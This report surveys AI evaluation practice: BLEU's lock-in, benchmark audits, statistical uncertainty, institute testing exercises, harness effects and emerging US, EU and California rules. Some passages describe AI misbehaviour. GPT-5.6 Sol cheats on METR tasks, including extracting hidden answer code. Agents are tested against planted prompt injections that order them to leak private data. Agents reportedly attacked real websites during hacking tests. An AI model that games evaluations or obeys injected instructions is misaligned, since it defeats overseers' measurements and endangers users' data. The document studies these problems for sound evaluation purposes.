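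*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) examined the systems entered in the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where people had rated the translations from 0 to 100. Papers typically claimed progress based on a gain of one or two BLEU points, but human ratings confirmed a gain of that size only about half the time. Even when two systems were three to five BLEU points apart, their human ratings did not differ significantly in about a quarter of cases.

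The evidence for BLEU was also weaker than it had looked. Each year WMT checked how closely automatic scores followed human ratings. For English-to-German translation, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.97, but it fell to 0.81 when Mathur and colleagues removed two systems that differed greatly in quality from the rest. Researchers could easily identify a very bad system with BLEU, but they needed to choose between good ones. Other automatic scores made fewer mistakes, and Mathur and colleagues advised researchers to stop using BLEU.

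Most machine translation researchers had ignored such advice for years. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) reviewed 769 papers published at the field's main conferences from 2010 to 2020 and found that 98.8% reported BLEU and 74.3% used it alone, without even human judges. The share using only BLEU rose to 82.1% in 2019 and 2020, even as evidence against it accumulated. Over the decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new scores that they claimed followed human judgement better, but 89% of these never appeared in any translation paper at those conferences except the ones that introduced them.

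Marie and colleagues suspect that researchers kept using BLEU so they could compare their results with earlier work. Reviewers also asked for it, and one said he was suspicious of a paper that reported a different score. But the comparisons were often worthless because researchers hadn't agreed on how to prepare the text before scoring it. Marie and colleagues scored one system's Chinese-to-English translations after different kinds of routine processing, such as separating punctuation from words. The scores ranged from 36.6 to 39.5, a bigger difference than the improvement most papers claimed. By 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers copied scores from earlier papers for comparison, often without knowing how the text had been processed.

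SacreBLEU, a program released in 2018, fixed the text processing and printed a record of the settings. Researchers adopted it slowly, even though it took almost no effort to use. The translation field had firmly standardized its metric, BLEU, but had barely standardized how to compute it. A strict rule about reporting settings and more freedom to choose the metric would have served researchers better.

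BLEU also comes closer than the QWERTY keyboard to meeting Liebowitz and Margolis's test for lock-in. A better alternative, a score called chrF, was published in 2015. It was as easy to compute as BLEU and matched human judgement more closely. Switching would have been easy, because anyone could report both scores in the same table.

It is much less certain whether BLEU held back translation itself. Neural networks took over the field in about 2016 and produced far better translations, and BLEU scores reflected the improvement. BLEU's bias against rule-based systems may not have mattered much either, since Mathur and colleagues note that by 2016 people also mostly preferred the statistical systems. Rule-based systems might have done better if fewer researchers had abandoned them, but there is no way to check. The clearest damage was to the published record, which filled with small gains that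 may have meant nothing.

Researchers have since moved away from BLEU. The organizers of WMT's competition for automatic scores subtitled their 2022 report "Stop Using BLEU" and recommended scores from neural networks trained on human ratings. In 2025, WMT used these kinds of scores and language-model judges for a preliminary ranking of translation systems, while human evaluators determined the official ranking. Many papers still report BLEU alongside a newer score.

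Like BLEU, its replacements can overstate a system's quality. Kocmi and colleagues warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that their automatic ranking may favour systems that produce many translations of a sentence and use an automatic score to pick one. Such systems do well on similar scores whether or not readers like the result. WMT can detect this because it still pays people to judge translations.

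### Crowded datasets and the quick replacement of GLUE

BLEU's dominance was part of a wider pattern. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) studied 43,140 uses of datasets in machine-learning papers. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers working on the same task increasingly concentrated on a few datasets, even though others kept creating new ones. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

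That could be lock-in, or it could be researchers recognizing the best datasets, and usage counts cannot distinguish the two. In translation, human ratings provided an independent check on whether BLEU was still a good choice, but few of the datasets that Koch and colleagues counted had a comparable check.

GLUE is the obvious case on the other side. Researchers at New York University and elsewhere released it in April 2018 as a common test of how well programs understand English. It averaged scores on nine tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Google's BERT model raised the best score sharply that October, and by the middle of 2019 several systems had passed the human average of about 87. Most of the same researchers had already published a harder successor, SuperGLUE, in May 2019. They kept two of the nine tasks and added new ones that were easy for people but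 difficult for existing systems. Systems passed the human score on SuperGLUE in early 2021.

A widely used benchmark can therefore be replaced in about a year. But GLUE's designers replaced it because the best systems all scored too high to tell apart, which everyone could see on the leaderboard. A failure of validity is harder to notice. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen showed in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) that systems trained on one of GLUE's tasks relied on crude shortcuts. Told that "the doctor was paid by the actor", they tended to conclude that the doctor paid the actor, apparently because the two sentences share so many words. Those systems had scored well on the original task, so no one could have detected the problem from their scores alone.

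BLEU scores never hit a ceiling of this kind. Two good human translators will choose different words, so even an excellent translation scores far below 100, and there always seemed to be room for another point or two. Without a ceiling that forces them to look for a new test, researchers can go on setting records for years on one that measures the wrong thing.

### Progress without a comparison group

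None of these fields can be compared with an otherwise identical field that had no common test. Speech researchers of the 1990s had shared recordings and a fixed measure, but they also had computers that could finish a useful experiment in less than a day. In the same year, TREC introduced both a common procedure and a collection about sixty times larger than the old ones. Either change alone might have produced much of the improvement. Comparing tasks that had a common test with tasks that lacked one would help only a little, because researchers tend to build tests for problems on which they already expect progress.

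Speech recognition and translation both progressed rapidly with a common test, even though the score used in translation was seriously flawed. The strongest claim against early standardization, that a bad standard brings a field to a halt, therefore doesn't fit this history. But the two fields might have moved faster or in a better direction with different tests.

BLEU also shows that keeping a standard informal doesn't always prevent lock-in. No law or treaty required it, but habit, reviewers' expectations and the wish to compare with old papers kept it in place for well over a decade after the 2006 critique. The speech tests and TREC were more formal, yet their organizers changed them often. TREC ran its spam test for three years and its genomics test for about five, then ended them and put the effort into other tasks.

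One likely reason is that somebody was in charge of them. NIST had the staff and money to collect new data, and GLUE's designers could announce a successor that people would take seriously. WMT could publish evidence against BLEU every year, but it had no authority over what other papers reported. These are only a few cases, and NIST's tests and GLUE also differed from BLEU in what they measured. Still, they suggest that having someone responsible for replacing a standard matters more than whether the standard is formal.

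## Audits and repeat tests of present AI evaluations

Researchers discovered BLEU's faults because they kept checking its scores against human judgement. Others now check AI evaluations by auditing how designers build benchmarks or by running one test under several conditions. Both sides of the standards debate cite the results. Supporters of early standardization need to show that the variety of methods does real harm, and opponents need to show that nobody yet knows which method should become the standard.

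### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. A small language model then screened out off-topic papers. Twenty-nine specialists reviewed the remaining 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Each paper had one specialist coder, who filled in a questionnaire about what the benchmark was meant to measure and its tasks, scoring and claims.

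| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| The paper defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of the papers that give one |
| All tasks come from convenient sources | 12.3% |
| Some tasks come from convenient sources | a further 27.0% |
| The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| The paper offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

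Together, the first two rows mean that only about 41% of the benchmarks rest on a definition most researchers would accept. Convenience sampling means using tasks because they are at hand. For example, some benchmarks reuse AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model that does well on it may still fail when the numbers are large.

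A standard could correct some of these faults much more easily than others. If conferences refused papers without error bars, the 16% figure would rise within a year. A committee could also impose a definition of "harmlessness", as DSM-III did for schizophrenia, but that would not settle what the word means or teach researchers anything about harmlessness.

The percentages are rough. Only 46 papers had two reviewers, whose agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it is weak evidence about the tests that laboratories and governments use for dangerous capabilities. It examined how designers built and justified their benchmarks, which doesn't fully settle whether the benchmarks are valid. Bean and colleagues found several gaps in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but still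 judged it generally valid for school mathematics. They were more doubtful about treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

NIST's own researchers describe the field in similar terms. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, list questions that they consider open, under three headings:

- **Validity.** How can designers establish construct validity? How well do tests before a model's release predict what happens afterwards? When can evaluators rely on one AI system to grade another?
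- **Interpretation.** How should evaluators express uncertainty? Which human performance makes a fair comparison? How can anyone compare or combine the results of different evaluations?
- **Measurement in the field.** How can researchers measure the effect of AI on real outcomes, such as whether it helps people carry out laboratory work?

NIST is drafting guidance on benchmark evaluations while these basic questions remain open. That is defensible if the guidance covers matters that don't depend on the answers, such as how to calculate the uncertainty of a score.

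### What a score implies about other questions

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. Evaluators usually report one percentage without saying which of the two they mean.

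Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. Model A always answers the same 80 correctly and misses the other 20, so its accuracy is exactly 80% and running the test again won't change that. Model B always answers the same 86 correctly, including 10 that A misses, but misses 4 that A gets right. On these 100 questions, B is 6 points better, with no uncertainty.

Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 86, and each model gives the same answers every time it is tested. A buyer usually cares about how the models would do on other questions of the same kind. If the 100 questions are a random sample of those, the standard error of A's score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, so A's accuracy on all such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. The standard error of the gap between the models is about 3.7 points, so B's true lead could plausibly be anywhere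 from −1 to 13 points, and B may be no better than A. Repeating the test on the same questions would not narrow this range, because the answers would not change. With 400 questions and the same pattern of results, the range would shrink to about 2 to 10 points, and B would be clearly ahead.

NIST applied its methods to 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report* notes that on one of them, a set of difficult science questions called GPQA-Diamond, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The agency also tried a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every AI model together. This approach gives narrower ranges but needs more assumptions. Surprisingly, it also showed that how difficult a question was for AI models had little to do with how hard its writer had labelled it.

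Models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time may fail on the same 30% of tasks every time, in which case its owner can avoid using it for them, or it may fail unpredictably on any task. A single run cannot distinguish the two. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models and recommends that NIST make repeated runs a basic requirement. The researchers ran each task five times and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall dependability, which included consistency between runs, barely improved.

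Evaluators could adopt both practices now, with any benchmark, and drop the benchmark later, but neither practice makes the questions representative. The range of 72 to 88% assumes a random sample, but about 39% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included at least some tasks chosen because they were readily available. Generalized accuracy also does not fully capture the construct, since a model might answer 80% of all questions like those in GPQA-Diamond and still be of little use to a working scientist.

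### Joint tests by government institutes

The international network of government institutes, now called NAAIMES, has published three joint testing exercises. Their main purpose was to study the testing methods, which makes them the field's closest equivalent to Regnault's comparison of thermometers. The second exercise, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), examined how well models' safeguards worked in languages from Cantonese to Telugu. The network published the results of the third, which tested agents, in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes that exercise in detail.

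One half of that exercise, which Singapore led, tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Two models each attempted 156 tasks in English and eight other languages. Singapore ran the main tests with its Moonshot software and sent the transcripts to the other institutes, which marked them in the languages they knew. Two other models also marked the transcripts. One disagreed with the human markers on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%.

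The judges were usually more lenient than people. In some tasks an agent started to carry out a malicious request and then paused to ask for details. People failed it because it had partly complied, while some judges passed it because the harm was incomplete. People also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. A common protocol could make every institute's marks agree by specifying one judge, but that would fix a boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour that the markers had not settled.

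The Farsi results show how a shared scoring rule can mislead. In some tasks, an agent opened a file that contained a planted instruction, such as an order to send the user's private data to a stranger. The agent passed if the instruction did not succeed. On the tasks about sensitive information, one model scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute, which marked the Farsi transcripts, suspected that the model was worse at following instructions in Farsi, including malicious ones, because it also failed more often at using its tools. The institute expected the model to become less safe as its Farsi improved. A pass in Farsi was therefore weaker evidence of caution than a pass in English, even though markers applied the same rule to both.

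The other half of the exercise, led by the UK, dealt with cybersecurity. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models, labelled E and F, on two collections of hacking puzzles called InterCode and Cybench. They began with identical settings and then changed one at a time:

- Rewording the prompt or removing one tool made no significant difference to the success rate.
- Doubling the amount of text that a model could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), added almost no successes.
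- Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt Model E but not Model F. (The list of key findings swaps the two models' names.)

The last result probably occurred because other settings, which differed between the models, already limited Model F's randomness. A rule requiring evaluators to test every model at the same temperature would have looked fair but still treated the two models differently.

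The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts on InterCode and 11% on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in 57% and 8%. Both benchmarks ranked the models in the same order, but Cybench is harder. A claim that a model "solves most hacking puzzles" would therefore depend mainly on which puzzles the evaluator picked, and agreement on settings would not have changed that. Two models and a few variations are too few to show that settings are generally unimportant.

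The test environment also had the same faults at all three institutes, such as missing files and blocked internet access, so comparing their scores would not have revealed them. A search of the transcripts for error messages found signs of these faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's.

The number of participants overstates how much independent testing took place. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) recorded what each institute did in all three exercises and found that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya went from marking transcripts to designing new fraud tasks, but they found no record that it ran a model itself. If the network endorses a method, its ten members' support should not count as ten independent confirmations that it works.

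### One model with several scores

A model's score on a benchmark can vary widely depending on the harness. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of puzzles with a general harness that isn't tailored to any company's model, and 95% with a harness that uses features the model's developer designed for managing information during long tasks.

The 60% is the better figure for a ranking, as long as every other model also ran on the general harness. The 95% is more useful to a customer who wants to know what the model can do in practice, if she has access to the developer's features. The 95% would also matter most for an assessment of dangerous capabilities, since a determined user can build a better harness too.

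Results can also vary widely when the harness stays the same. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating in a higher share of its attempts than for any other public model on this harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

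| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond what METR's tasks can measure |

The rule for scoring cheating can matter a great deal. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task. It solves the task honestly three times, fails three times without cheating and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success and 50% (3 out of 6) if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so this task is beyond the horizon under the first rule, within it under the second and exactly at it under the third.

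Each of the three rules affects the result. A model that copies an answer might have been able to work it out, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability, while counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

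METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. An evaluator with discretion could rely on other evidence, but a regulator with a legal pass mark of, say, 50 hours would have had to choose one of the three figures.

METR's usual rule was reasonable when models seldom cheated, because all three treatments would have given nearly the same answer. Evaluators could have written any of them into a standard without noticing that the choice was important. Settings that hardly matter for today's models may also become decisive, so evaluators have reason to record them even when nobody disputes them.

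### Would a single harness have helped?

Advocates of early standardization can cite inconsistent results as proof that common protocols are overdue. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that published scores for LLaMA 65B on the MMLU exam include both 63.7 and 48.8, purely because evaluators used different harnesses. *Evaluation Cards*, which analyses about 100,000 published results, found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so most published scores have never had a public check. Where several organizations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases.

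Opponents of early standardization can argue that the same cases show nobody knows which protocol to standardize. A committee that wrote one today would have to decide, with little evidence, whether a developer's own features count as part of the model, whether cheating counts as failure, and which AI judge to trust.

Each side is right about some of the disagreements. Many come from accidents of software or labelling that no evaluator would defend. For instance, the perplexity of Llama-2-7B, which measures how badly the model predicts a text, is 5.5 on one standard text if the evaluator averages over tokens and 8.8 if she averages over words, although the model's predictions are identical. Other disagreements are about what to measure, and a common harness would affect these quite differently from the first kind.

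| Disagreement | Source | Effect of one common harness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B scores 63.7 or 48.8 on MMLU | Two versions of the same exam | Removes it |
| Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.5 or 8.8 | Averages over tokens or words | Removes it, as would a clear label |
| AI judges and people mark agents differently | No settled line between safe and unsafe | Hides it, if the harness includes a judge |
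| GPT-5.6 Sol has a horizon of 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | Three ways to count cheating | None, since METR used only one harness |

Sharing a harness does not guarantee the same result. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a widely used harness from Stanford, and compared the results with HELM's published records. On one benchmark, both runs followed the same recipe but covered different questions because another piece of software had changed the order of the data. On another, the official records for one model contained only empty answers, all marked zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. A common harness would need fixed versions of the data and of the software that serves the model before other teams could rely on it.

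A harness can also favour one model over another. Batzner and colleagues compared two agent harnesses on the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark. Using Claude Code instead of CORE-Agent substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another. If evaluators had agreed on either harness, they would have had comparable scores for the two models but would not have seen that the comparison depended on the harness.

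One remedy is to publish two scores for each model, one from a common harness and one from a harness its developer chooses. Readers can then compare models under equal conditions and see how much better each does with its developer's chosen harness. This costs more, and a developer might tune its own features to the benchmark, so the second score should come with a description of what the developer supplied. Publishing both scores still seems better than publishing either alone, and evaluators can still agree early on a common harness as long as they also report results from others.

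Keeping several tests of the same construct in use also lets researchers check them against one another, which a single benchmark would not allow. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that if benchmarks such as MATH, FrontierMath and AIME all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should converge to some degree. The pattern of correlations should also separate mathematical reasoning from other abilities.

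### Recording the method without choosing it

Every Eval Ever, a project that Batzner and colleagues describe, tries to standardize only how evaluations are recorded. It consists of a common file format and a public database. Each record covers one run and lists who ran it, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means, including whether higher is better. Contributors can also attach the model's answer to every question. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results from 2,273 benchmarks, originally in 31 formats.

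The designers kept the method open by accepting incomplete and conflicting records. The database includes both MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B and names the harness used for each, so nobody had to decide which was correct. New versions of the format can add fields without changes to old records, so a revision does not make old and new scores incomparable, as new test items would.

Full records also let others apply a different rule later. If an evaluator stores every attempt and marks the ones in which the model cheated, a reader can calculate all three of METR's estimates instead of relying on the evaluator's choice. Old answers are worth keeping because rerunning the evaluations in the database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, by the project's own conservative estimate.

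A reporting format can still shape what people pay attention to. A piece of information became a standard field only if it already appeared in at least one evaluation tool or published result and most contributors considered it necessary. Important information that nobody reports yet would therefore have to go into a space for additional details, where it is harder to search. The format also suits tests of a single model on text better than comparisons by human users or tests of several agents together. These constraints are much milder than those of a compulsory benchmark, and the project can revise them easily.

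The greater weakness is that a format cannot supply facts that evaluators never recorded. Batzner and colleagues found that, with each of the 31 source formats weighted equally, an average of only 23% of records stated the temperature and 27% stated the service or platform that ran the model. When an old result and a rerun disagree, the database can show the difference, but without these details nobody may be able to explain it.

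The designers had good reason to be permissive with old data, because making every field compulsory would have excluded most existing results. Missing information is harder to justify in new results. *Evaluation Cards* examined cases where a model's developer and an outside party had both published a score, and checked whether each had also published the basic settings needed to reproduce it. Outside parties had done so 16.6% of the time and developers 0.0%, although developers presumably know their own settings. A conference, funder or buyer could require those few settings for every new score while leaving evaluators free to choose the benchmark, harness and scoring rule.

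## What standards bodies and regulators are fixing now

Most official guidance on AI evaluation is voluntary, and most of the binding law doesn't specify how to run a test. The two are starting to connect, because a law or contract can refer to guidance that was voluntary when published. The contents of the voluntary guidance therefore matter as much as what the law requires today.

### One American draft and its descendants

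NIST published its draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The draft covers automatically scored tests and explains to technical staff how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. NIST called the practices preliminary and asked readers which were established, which were only emerging, and when other kinds of evaluation would be more useful. NIST does not seem to have published a final version.

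Two weeks after the draft came out, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out eight areas of agreement and five open questions from the international network of government institutes. Most of the agreement concerns planning and disclosure. Evaluators should decide on the purpose of a test beforehand, describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat them, and write their main findings so that policymakers can understand them. They should also check transcripts for faults, report the uncertainty in their scores, and consider how a system works in other languages and cultures. These recommendations don't commit anyone to a particular benchmark, so they are unlikely to prevent the adoption of a better one.

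Participants did not agree on whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. They also left open how to test a complete AI product and not just the model inside it. Reporting formats are relatively safe to standardize, but participants still disagreed on how flexible a template should be. Evaluations differ so much that the experts were unsure how much a single form could cover.

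They also left open what evaluators should publish. Canada's institute later addressed this question in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which says that informed decisions and oversight require good reporting. According to AISI, the Canadians favour openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would withhold sensitive material such as questions about biological weapons or ways of defeating a model's safeguards. A rule that evaluators must publish everything would therefore be wrong for some of the most important tests, but a template could require them to state what they had withheld and why.

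The network's longer guidance, published in July, builds on the NIST draft. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus in the February list "preliminary" and notes that it reflects many of the efforts of NIST's own AI centre.

The network also built on the draft before NIST had finalized it. If NIST changes its advice in response to the comments, the network will have to amend its own document or depart from NIST's. Either would be fairly easy now, but harder once laws and contracts refer to these documents too.

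### What the July guidance prescribes

The network writes mainly for third-party evaluators, organizations that test models they did not build. It gives specific guidance on a few points but leaves many choices to the evaluators. For example, how strictly they should standardize prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn.

An evaluator who adjusts her prompts on the same questions that produce the final score can make a model look better than it is. NAAIMES considers this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. The evaluator explores with a handful of questions, adjusts her prompts and settings on 70 to 80% of them, and reserves the remaining 20 to 30% for the score she reports.

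Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. The evaluator uses 3 to explore, 72 to make adjustments and 25 for the final test, and the model gets 20 of those 25 right. Its score is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25), or 8 points. With all 100 questions, the standard error would have been 4 points. A second team that tested the same model on a different 25 questions could easily report a score 10 points higher or lower. The rule protects against one kind of error but increases sampling error, and it makes scores less comparable unless every team divides the questions in the same way.

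The network explains in a footnote that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions in each set usually matters more. A regulator who copied the percentages without the footnote would impose a bad rule on small benchmarks.

The guidance on validity is sensible but much less specific. Evaluators should define what they want to measure, justify the benchmark's relevance to real uses, compare it with similar tests and discuss its limitations. If an AI model marks the answers, they should check a representative sample of its marks against human judgement. Evaluators could do all of this and still choose a test that measures the wrong thing, because the network can tell them which questions to ask but not what evidence would be enough. The network also treats the interpretation of results as out of scope, although much of the scientific dispute is about interpretation.

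The network also leaves out whole kinds of evaluation:

- tests of agents that use tools and carry out long tasks
- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- assessments that need an expert's judgement
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- human uplift studies

The network's guidance refers readers to other documents for agents and human uplift. This restraint fits the case against early standardization, since methods in these areas are less settled. But an organization new to testing now has detailed instructions for question-and-answer tests and only a reading list for agents. The most alarming incidents of 2026 involved agents. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) recounts how some agents attacked business and government websites while evaluators were testing their ability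 to hack. The network plans to give agents particular attention in its next guidance. Until then, evaluators may give automated question sets more weight than they deserve because official instructions exist for them.

### Building a test or taking a common one

NIST's second draft, AI 200-2, sets out the four-stage method for organizations to build their own assessments. NIST calls such an assessment a TEVV-Athlon, after "test, evaluation, verification and validation" and athletic contests with several events. The events produce data on the concepts the organization wants to measure. According to ANSI, NIST offers this as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. In an earlier draft, NIST had already rejected the idea that a single meaningful evaluation could measure all of AI.

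For example, a hospital following the four stages might test whether a model leaves important facts out of patients' notes, while a bank following them might test whether it can recognize a fraudulent payment. Each would learn more about its own risks than from a general exam, but nobody could rank models by comparing the two sets of scores. Because the standard contains no test, it would carry little danger of lock-in to a bad one, but it also does little to make results comparable. NIST took comments on it until 6 October 2026.

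NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, launched in July, instead uses common tests to score models on unseen data. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, developers can submit models, and outside experts can submit datasets and tasks and find out how leading models perform on them. The first tasks are for models that handle both images and text, and come from quantum science, genomics and public safety. PYMNTS reports that NIST plans four phases, with more datasets and methods in the later ones.

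Letting outsiders contribute tasks should make it easier to correct a narrow choice of tests. But because the data are secret, critics will find it harder to spot bad questions. Evaluators could partly address this by releasing questions they no longer use.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, fixes much more. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, has twelve hazard categories, from violent crime and weapons to defamation and unqualified medical or financial advice. MLCommons gives a model about 12,000 secret prompts, and AI judges decide whether each response is acceptable. The model then receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Anyone who adopts AILuminate therefore accepts its vocabulary, procedure, test items and grade boundaries.

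Most of the grades are based on comparing a model with a reference, which MLCommons built from small, openly available models that did well on the test. A model is Good if it gives less than 1.5 times as many unacceptable responses as the reference, and Fair if it gives between 1.5 and 3 times as many. If the reference fails on 2% of prompts and a new model fails on 2.5%, the new model is Good. If MLCommons later adopts a better reference that fails on only 1%, the same model becomes Fair. MLCommons can therefore make these grades stricter as models improve, without waiting for a legislature. But if a buyer's contract requires a grade of Good, MLCommons can change what that contract requires.

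The list of hazards may be harder to revise than the grades. A harm left off the list gets no prompts and has no effect on the grade. Version 1.0 also judged responses to single prompts, so it could not show, for instance, whether a chatbot encourages a user's delusions over weeks of conversation. Buyers may take a high grade to mean that a system is safe in ways the benchmark never tested.

### How European law could turn guidance into a fixed method

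The EU's AI Act requires the protocols for testing models with systemic risk to be both standardised and state of the art. These demands can conflict because agreeing on a protocol takes time, and researchers may find a better one in the meantime.

Until a harmonised European standard exists, providers can show that they comply with the Act by relying on a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume it has met the duties the standard covers. Providers that follow neither the code nor a standard have to show the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

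NAAIMES notes that the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The code does not prescribe a particular benchmark. A test has internal validity if its result has the cause the evaluator thinks it has. The coding test with the leftover solutions file would fail this requirement. External validity means that a test's results carry over to conditions outside it.

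This requirement sets a standard of evidence and leaves providers free to choose their tests as long as they can defend them. It might also lead companies to fund research on validity, where evidence is scarce. But officials must judge the defence, and NIST's own researchers still consider how to establish construct validity an open question. Without agreed criteria, a provider might satisfy the requirement with a few plausible paragraphs.

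A harmonised standard that named a test would create stronger pressure to keep using that test. Suppose it named test A and researchers later showed that test B was better. A provider that ran A would have the presumption of conformity, while one that ran only B would have to justify itself to the Commission. Even a provider convinced by the research would keep running A. It might also run B if that took little extra work, but it would have no legal reason to. The EU could avoid much of this pressure by writing a standard that, like the code, sets out how to justify and document a test without naming one.

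### California regulates the evaluators

California has so far concentrated on the people who carry out evaluations, whom the technical documents barely mention. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that his office describes as the country's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 lets auditors seek official credentials as "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of auditors.

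Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 2029 nobody in California may sell an audit of compliance with the state's AI laws without registering. An executive order has since brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial interest could impair their objectivity. Their reports must give the audit's scope, objectives and results, with supporting documents. Neither law requires AI companies to be audited, but an audit can help reduce their legal liability for harm.

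To register, an auditor also has to supply an operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). This requirement could give voluntary guidance legal weight. An auditor who cites NIST will find her procedure easier to defend than one who has devised a better test herself, and her client may want the safer choice in case of a lawsuit. The law does not require this outcome, and much will depend on how officials and courts treat unusual methods.

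One provision requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. If those documents include the model's answers, and researchers can get access to them, researchers will be able to apply a new scoring rule to old evaluations.

The laws also leave auditors dependent on the companies that hire them. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that a METR employee told a state Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. On 18 November, four experts convened by Newsom recommended that California license auditors, have the power to revoke their licences, and consider having officials assign evaluations to them. The group also wants state standards for safety, security and transparency that refer to national and international ones.

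If California adopted these legislative proposals, it would begin to regulate what companies test as well as who tests it. Their central principle, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), is that the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

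Having officials assign auditors could help evaluation science in a way that supporters of the idea don't seem to have emphasized. A state office could give the same model to two auditors with different methods and compare their findings, while a company that pays for its own audit has little reason to buy a second one that uses a different method. But the office could also assign work only to auditors who follow the same approved procedure.

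The documents differ both in what they fix and in who has to follow them.

| Document | What it fixes | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Vocabulary, and practices for protocols and reports | Nobody |
| Network guidance, July 2026 | Much the same, for automated tests | Nobody |
| NIST AI 200-2 (draft) | A procedure for designing tests | Nobody |
| AILuminate | Hazards, protocol, test items and grades | Anyone who wants a grade |
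| EU code of practice | The qualities a provider must demonstrate in its tests | Providers that sign it |
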